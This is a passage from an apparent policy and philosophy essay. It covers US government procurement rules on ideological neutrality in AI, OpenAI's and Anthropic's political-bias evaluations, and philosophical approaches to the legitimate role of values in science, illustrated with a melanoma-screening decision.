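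Agencies must ask each vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may ask for more, including how the developer trained the model, which answers it filters out, and the results of any tests for political bias. The memo sets no pass mark for these tests. Like the European process standards, it lists the documents to collect but does not define what is good enough, so agencies must decide. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

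The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the government, proposed stricter terms in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), again named DEI as a dogma. The clause would have let the government test a model at any time for "unsolicited ideological content" without disclosing the benchmarks it used.

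Keeping benchmarks secret can be justified, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. But the clause didn't define ideological content, so the definition, which is a value choice, would have been hidden in the benchmark. A supplier whose model failed might never learn whether the model had stated a falsehood or an accurate claim that officials disliked. The law firm Baker Botts also warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, although state laws increasingly require such tests.

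A revised draft of the GSA's AI clause in June drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors as saying that companies operating someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

The GSA clause that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time.

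In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) collected reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but feared that officials could label content ideological to reject a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left some room for political pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

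The executive order itself still applies, and other agencies have adopted its principles more directly. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter about them. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language in a memo of 20 October. Each part of the Pentagon can adapt that language to its own purchases, so two offices could ask for different evidence about the same model.

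### Removing topics from a list of risks

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House published an AI Action Plan. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, AI that the government buys should, under the plan, reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". In the plan, the White House also told NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

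That guide, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), is voluntary. It names characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, reliability, privacy and fairness, and describes how organisations can look for and deal with risks. NIST acknowledges the White House's instruction and says it is working on a revised version. It still listed the removal among its tasks in March 2026 (NIST, 2026) and has kept the 2023 version on its website.

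Organisations use a guide like NIST's partly to find out which risks to look for. If NIST deleted the word "misinformation", some would probably stop testing for it, though a company could still worry about it. NIST's editors also have to decide how much to delete. People will disagree, for example, about whether the 2023 summary's warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities" counts as a reference to DEI.

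Both versions involve a judgement about which harms deserve attention, so neither list rests on evidence alone. NIST developed the first through workshops and public comments, and an elected president's administration ordered the change, so either version could be defended as having some legitimacy.

NIST states that the guide "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Each organisation that follows the guide sets its own limit. Removing three topics would leave organisations free to set that limit, but it would affect which risks they thought to measure.

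### How two developers test for bias

Vought's memo mentions testing a model for political bias by giving it matching prompts from opposite sides and comparing its answers. Developers already had their own reasons to run tests like this. OpenAI argues that people can use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect its users' independence if it favours one side. Both companies also had a commercial reason. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

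OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which the company took from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

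- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

The worst scores among older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced the most bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

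OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those on nonpolitical topics. If only one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

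The five faults don't include factual errors, so the test bears mainly on the executive order's second principle and gives little evidence about the first. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, similarly argued that the details of the test don't match the company's talk of objectivity.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models compared, graded the answers. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The grader separately records whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. The table gives the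 results for four models.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic considers the top four models about equal. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and cautions that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

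To check its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent but, as with the forensic dentists, not that it is correct. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that the graders differed on what counts as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's scores differed most for Llama 4.

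### Choices inside the tests

Both companies had to decide which disputes have more than one reasonable side. OpenAI's grader penalises one-sided answers only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These rules are sensible, but someone has to judge when they apply. Party platforms are a poor guide to which views are reasonable, although they are a convenient source of disagreements. In 1856, America's main parties disagreed about whether slavery should spread to new territories, so a test built from their platforms would have rewarded a model for treating the two positions alike.

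Balance can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a test covers 100 topics, and on ten of them nearly all the evidence supports one side. Model A always makes the two sides look equally strong. Model B does this on 90 topics and follows the evidence on the other ten. A grader that checks whether the evidence for each side looks similarly strong gives A 100% and B 90%, although B is more truthful. The models tie if the designers drop the ten topics, and B scores higher if they add a score for accuracy.

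Neither company wants a model like A. Anthropic tells Claude to be accurate on every topic, and OpenAI's grader is not supposed to penalise a model for disagreeing with a user about facts. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality without ranking them. Under the order, a model should express uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which suggests that truth should take priority over neutrality when the evidence is clear. But officials and developers would still have to agree on which sources are reliable, and people on opposite sides of a political dispute often trust different ones.

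OpenAI's test also depends on a judgement about where the political centre lies. OpenAI labels a question about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico "conservative neutral", but many liberals would deny that the border is open. The matching "liberal neutral" question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants who cross the border, and many conservatives would answer that they oppose only illegal immigration. Such judgements make it hard to interpret OpenAI's finding that charged liberal prompts have more effect than charged conservative ones. The models may be easier to pull to the left, or OpenAI may have written more provocative liberal prompts. A panel of voters could rate the prompts, but someone would have to choose its members.

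The political centre also differs between countries. Healthcare policies that divide Democrats from Republicans may not divide the main parties in Britain or Japan. Anthropic says that it looked mainly at American politics and weighted every topic equally, and suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about most. OpenAI reports early signs that its five types of bias appear in other regions too, but a model that shows the same type of bias in two countries may still need to give a different answer in each to count as balanced.

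OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, but even these do not score zero for bias. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric. The writers may have let some bias in, or the grader may be penalising something harmless. Deciding which requires a view of what an objective answer looks like.

Another approach is to ask the public. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors had people judge models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. When prompted, many models could adopt a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Such ratings come closer to measuring common acceptability than a grader's rubric does, because they record what people on both sides think. But an accurate answer can sound slanted to someone who dislikes it, so a developer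 that followed these ratings everywhere could make its model more popular and less truthful. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company has also consulted people with different politics through feedback sessions with users and civil society groups.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model could be completely neutral. On any political topic, they say, a model cannot avoid taking some kind of position, and even silence can help one side. For example, a model that refuses to discuss whether a voting rule is fair may help whoever benefits from keeping it. They add that evaluating neutrality is also often impossible in theory. There are technical obstacles too, since the training data and the people who rate a model's answers may be biased, often unintentionally.

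They nonetheless think that approximations of neutrality can be practical and valuable, depending on the context. No melanoma software is perfect either, yet hospitals can tell which product misses fewer cancers. Models' neutrality can be compared in the same way when the differences are large and obvious. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's, supporters of both parties can see the unequal treatment. The gap between Llama 4's score of 66% and Gemini's 97% may reflect many differences of that kind.

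It holds less well for small differences. People who disagree about how to treat cancer can usually agree on whether a biopsy found it, and so on which software is more accurate, but people with different politics may want opposite changes to a model. Adding a counterargument to every persuasive essay would raise a model's score for acknowledging opposing views, but a user who asked for a persuasive essay might think the result was worse. The three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to about 40 of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, so leaving out a few disputed topics could reverse their order.

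A federal agency could therefore use paired prompts to reject a model that helps one party's supporters and refuses the other's, and both parties might accept the result. The agency would have much more trouble using them to enforce a ban on "unsolicited ideological content". If a model mentions systemic racism when an official asks about gaps in health spending, the agency can check whether the facts in the answer are right and whether the model treats an opposing question the same way. It would still have to decide whether the concept belongs in a truthful answer, which is what the two sides disagree about.

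## Ways of settling value choices openly

A federal agency deciding whether "systemic racism" belongs in a truthful answer, or a committee deciding how many qualified applicants hiring software may reject, cannot settle the question with a test. Some ways of deciding are still clearly worse than others. A regulator does her job when she demands stronger evidence about a drug than about a belt buckle, but not when she ignores a bad trial because she owns shares in the manufacturer. Anyone who gives up the value-free ideal needs some way to tell such cases apart.

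### The new demarcation problem

Holman and Wilholt (2022) named the problem of distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influences of values on science "the new demarcation problem", after the old problem of distinguishing science from pseudoscience. Brown stresses that the new problem is separate from the question of whether science should be value-free, so finding fault with one solution does not show that it should be.

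In the talk *The New Demarcation Problem*, Holman suggests asking what the value-free ideal was for before discarding it. It was supposed to keep scientists pursuing the truth, make their results usable by people with different goals, and give science broad public authority. Holman's example is Primodos, a large dose of hormones once used as a pregnancy test, which some people feared caused birth defects. British regulators tried to take values into account while still producing knowledge that served all three purposes. When the government declassified the records 50 years later, the regulators' handling of values revived suspicions of a cover-up. Holman argues that no current proposal serves all three purposes.

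Part of the difficulty is that people have two different worries, which de Melo-Martín (2024) separates in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*. One is distortion. For example, some industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen, used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. In some of these studies, even rats given a powerful oestrogenic drug showed no effect, and the researchers didn't report this. Readers therefore thought the chemical was safer than the evidence warranted.

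The other worry is imposition. A toxicologist who cares most about public health may conclude from uncertain evidence that a chemical is toxic, and regulators may then ban it. People who would have weighed the risks differently now have to live with her priorities, even though she hasn't distorted anything. De Melo-Martín points out that this worry concerns how someone chose the values, not whether they are good ones. Preventing distortion may therefore do nothing to prevent imposition.

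### Values that raise the bar

Douglas's rule that values are never evidence mainly addresses distortion. In *The Rightful Place of Science*, she says that a value plays a direct role when it is a reason for a decision, and an indirect role when it helps someone judge whether the evidence is sufficient. She allows both roles when scientists choose what to study and how. A researcher may study melanoma because her mother died of it, or avoid a method because it would hurt patients. But when scientists describe data or draw conclusions, she allows only the indirect role. A tester may ask for stronger evidence that software is safe because a mistake could kill someone, but she may not reject the evidence because she dislikes the manufacturer.

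The best argument for this rule is that it keeps disputes open to evidence. If the tester isn't convinced, her colleagues can ask what would convince her and then look for it. Douglas applies the rule to an uncomfortable case that she thinks unlikely, in which there is strong evidence that men and women differ in mathematical ability. Someone committed to equality could ask for more evidence and say what kind, but could not dismiss the existing evidence because of what it implied.

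Uygun Tunç and Tunç object that moving the threshold far enough has the same effect as treating values as evidence. A company that wants its software to pass can set a standard so low that almost anything meets it, and a critic can demand more evidence than any trial could provide. Psychologists have shown that loose enough standards can produce evidence that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. So there has to be some limit on moving the threshold. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that if the limit is purely epistemic, Douglas has brought back the value-free ideal, and that without a limit, values can determine the result. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, also doubts that the distinction helps much in regulating what scientists do.

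This objection is weaker if someone sets the threshold before the trial, when nobody knows which result it will favour. But the safeguard then depends largely on the timing of the decision and the authority of the person who makes it, and Douglas's distinction covers neither. She accepts that her rule is only a "minimum floor" and that scientists also need good values, diverse communities and sound institutions.

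*Towards A Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* suggests that the rule may also be too strict, because a good ethical argument takes more discipline than a wish and because some scientific claims are partly evaluative. The rule does seem too strict for these mixed claims. Someone who says that software finds the patients with the greatest needs has to defend a view of need. A moral argument is the proper way to defend that view, but it gives her no reason to believe that the software finds those patients.

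### Standards that everyone shares

Torsten Wilholt thinks research communities, rather than individual scientists, should make the choice by agreeing on conventions that everyone follows, such as the 5% significance level. Two scientists with opposite politics would then draw the same conclusion from the same data. The convention still reflects somebody's values, but no one can adjust it to please an employer.

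Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, give the example of an article about one of the particle detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, which had 2,926 authors. None of them could have checked how each of the others weighed false positives against false negatives. A patient who reads that an app "detects melanoma" is even less likely to find out what its maker counted as success.

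Stephen John, who criticised Betz's defence of hedging, thinks the shared standard for public claims should also be high. Suppose a scientist who loves wild bees announces that an insecticide harms them once she is 90% sure. A farmer who wants near-certainty before giving up the insecticide can't rely on her announcement. If scientists made public claims only on evidence strong enough for almost everyone, the farmer and a beekeeper could both rely on them.

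The drawback is that scientists would have to leave a lot unsaid. Most people would avoid a substance that was 70% likely to be a serious carcinogen, but under John's rule scientists could not publicly report that finding. John suggests they could share such findings unofficially. Boulicault and Schroeder fear that people would confuse official and unofficial statements. Douglas objects that a very high standard reflects the harm from making false claims but not the harm from waiting too long to make true ones.

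A high standard also can't settle every choice. For example, it can't settle whether to require equal error rates or equal precision, because neither is a stricter version of the other. A standards body could pick one so that everyone knew what "fair" meant on a certificate, much as a country picks a side of the road to drive on. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, considers the similar idea of flipping a coin when the evidence doesn't favour either of two theories, and replies that deciding to flip a coin is itself a practical decision, made for reasons that involve values. An arbitrary choice is harmless for driving because both sides of the road suit everyone equally well. It is harder to defend for a risk score, where one measure puts the burden on defendants and another on future victims.

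### Disclosing the choices

Disclosure is attractive because it lets readers keep their own values. In an example from Schroeder's *Democratic Values*, a researcher counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault, though she could have put it in the broader category of sexual misconduct. If she discloses this choice and publishes the separate figures, a reader who disagrees can move the cases to the other category.

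But few studies are so simple. In 1996, the Global Burden of Disease Study reported that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11% of the world's ill health, and many researchers and officials repeated the figure. Its scientists had given less weight to health losses further in the future and more weight to losses in the middle years of life. Without those two adjustments, the figure was 5.6%. The scientists had good arguments for both adjustments, acknowledged that these were value judgements, and published the alternative figure, but they didn't qualify their headline claim. Schroeder found more than ten value choices that affected the study's results, and he thinks a lay reader would find it virtually impossible to work out how they interacted.

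Disclosing a value choice does little more than warn readers if they can't trace its effect. Schroeder compares this to disclosing a doctor's financial ties to a drug company. A reader who learns of the ties knows to be suspicious but not how to correct the results, which is partly why more medical schools and journals now ban serious conflicts of interest.

A hospital with its own statisticians can use much more information than a patient can. A decision curve, for example, makes it fairly easy to see the effect of changing one weight. But even a hospital could hardly work through every combination of the choices behind a test.

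Readers could instead find experts who share their values and trust those experts' conclusions. Schroeder thinks this would work in a few cases, such as research by an openly environmentalist group. But he worries that each political side would end up with its own science and blame every disagreement on values, when most disagreements come from bad science.

### Asking the public

Schroeder proposes that scientists base their headline results on the public's values and put analyses based on other values in an appendix. Scientific societies could use surveys or citizens' panels to find out what the public values, so that individual laboratories wouldn't have to. The societies would correct views that depended on factual mistakes and exclude racist or sexist ones.

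Settling value choices democratically is the most direct answer to the worry that they are imposed on people. People in a democracy regularly accept laws they voted against, because they had a fair say, and Schroeder thinks they could accept a scientific standard for the same reason. Scientists would also have a common reference point, since an environmentalist and an industrialist who both did good work would report roughly the same headline result.

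Schroeder admits that the argument works better for public decisions than for private ones. Suppose a study based on the public's values finds a pesticide safe, but Sally worries about her health much more than most people do. She should accept that the government may permit the pesticide, but she has no reason to rely on the study when deciding what to spray in her own garden. She needs an analysis based on her own lower tolerance for risk, and such an analysis may not exist.

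People who are nearly always in the minority have a more serious complaint. Schroeder replies that democracy rests on the equal worth of citizens, so the values of a group that has suffered exclusion, such as disabled people, may deserve more weight than the group's numbers would give them. Le Bihan (2023), in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, argues that democratic values won't be enough to secure trust, given polarisation and marginalisation. Schroeder suggests that a public split into two camps may have two sets of democratic values. A scientist could then report a result for each set, but a certifier has to make a single decision to pass or fail a product. The philosopher Kristen Intemann had proposed "democratic endorsement" as a test of legitimate aims. Korf, in *Respecting Public Investment in Science Through Criteria for Legitimate Non-Epistemic Value Influence*, examines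 four interpretations of this test and finds problems with all of them.

A majority can also be unjust. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder imagines a public panel that wants researchers to believe white patients' reports of pain but question those of Black patients. He argues that the researchers must refuse because a majority's authority comes from the equality of citizens, so it has no authority to treat some of them as inferior. He doesn't appeal to how strongly the researchers disagree or how much harm the panel's view would do, because researchers who could overrule the public on those grounds would soon be imposing their own values again. The resulting veto is narrow, so a researcher who merely thinks the public overemphasizes literacy and numeracy when judging schools would have to accept the public's view.

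The health-cost algorithm shows how an injustice could get past this veto. Predicting spending sounds neutral, and an unprejudiced panel might have approved it as a sensible way to find sick patients. Nobody would have seen a racist value to exclude until someone compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

### Agreement for different reasons

People can sometimes agree on a rule without settling their disagreements about values. The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could be both just and stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He answered that they might all support the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A devout believer may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may support it because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls called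 this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to win.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for something similar on a smaller scale. Judges often agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of law. People may likewise agree to protect an endangered species even though some value nature for its own sake, some want a stable ecosystem, and others think the species might yield a medicine.

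People could agree on IEEE's four conditions for trust for different reasons. A police chief may want effective software because it catches more criminals, and a defence lawyer may want it because it accuses fewer innocent people, but both would object to untested software.

The agreement may end when someone has to put a number on "effective". The police chief might accept 20 false accusations to catch 100 criminals, while the lawyer might accept two. Sunstein recognised that people can likewise agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. But he thought that people with different theories could often agree most easily on a particular case. The chief and the lawyer might both reject a program that made 50 false accusations for every criminal it caught, even if they couldn't agree on a general limit. A standards body seeking agreement should therefore try specific cases as well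 as broad principles.

The parties to this kind of agreement may reach it at the expense of people who had no part in it. A software company and an employer, for example, could agree for different reasons on a limit that rejected applicants would never have accepted.

### One screening decision

Suppose a national health service wants melanoma software that finds at least 90% of melanomas. In a trial, a product finds 184 out of 200, or 92%, but luck may have helped. If every level of recall seemed equally likely before the trial, there is now about an 80% chance that the product's true recall is at least 90%. The service has to decide whether an 80% chance is high enough. Under the cost rule, it is for anyone who thinks wrongly accepting the software would be at most four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

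| Approach | How the service decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas's rule | Officials weigh the harms of both errors, without treating their hopes as evidence | Depends on the officials |
| Shared convention | The usual 5% significance level applies, so the product must find 188 of the 200 | Reject |
| Disclosure | The service publishes the data and the choices behind them | Each clinic decides |
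| Public values | A citizens' panel sets the required chance at, say, 75% | Accept |
| Agreement for different reasons | The service looks for a plan that all sides can support | Perhaps a limited trial |

Douglas's rule would stop an official from passing the product on the grounds that a minister had already announced it. But it would allow one official to require a 95% chance because false reassurance can kill, and another to require 70% because many towns have no dermatologist.

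The result is clear under the convention, and the next developer would face the same test. A stricter 1% level, closer to what John has in mind, would require 190 melanomas. Either way, people who can't see a dermatologist would go without software that is probably good enough.

If the value choices are disclosed, a clinic with a six-month waiting list might buy the software while one with no waiting list might refuse it, and both could be right. But disclosure doesn't help if the health service runs a single programme for the whole country. Where clinics can choose for themselves, patients would still have to accept whatever their local clinic chose.

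The panel's answer has the best claim to represent patients as a whole, but it might not suit all of them. Suppose only ten of the 200 melanomas were in people with dark skin, and the software found seven of those ten. The panel must not treat these patients' cancers as less important, but it would still have to choose between making everyone wait for a larger study and offering the software first to the people for whom it probably works. Concern for equality gives some reason to choose either option.

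An economist who would accept a 60% chance, a dermatologist who wants 85% and a cancer charity that wants 95% can't agree on this product. But they might all support using it for a year in the towns with the longest waits, with doctors re-examining some of the people it clears. The economist would expect to save money, the charity would expect to find cancers sooner, and the dermatologist would get better evidence. They would probably disagree again about how many missed cancers should end the trial early.

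The service could also combine these approaches. A panel could set the required chance before any trial, and the service could apply it to every product. Officials could follow Douglas's rule when labelling borderline growths, and publish their decisions. But panels are expensive, and a health service may buy hundreds of AI products. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"?* (2022), which covers 50 years of environmental and health policy, suggests a single strategy may not suit every setting in which scientists give advice.

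Boulicault and Schroeder propose using high fixed standards for research of little practical importance and public values for research of great importance. For cases in between, they think it matters more that scientists all use the same approach than which one they use. They compare this to how American ethics boards decide whether a study on human subjects needs no review, a quick review or a full one, usually without much disagreement. A health service could similarly hold a panel on cancer screening and apply a fixed rule to software that sends appointment reminders. Software that decides which patients a nurse should phone first would be harder to classify. Managers might consider it routine, but the patients at the bottom of the list might want a panel.
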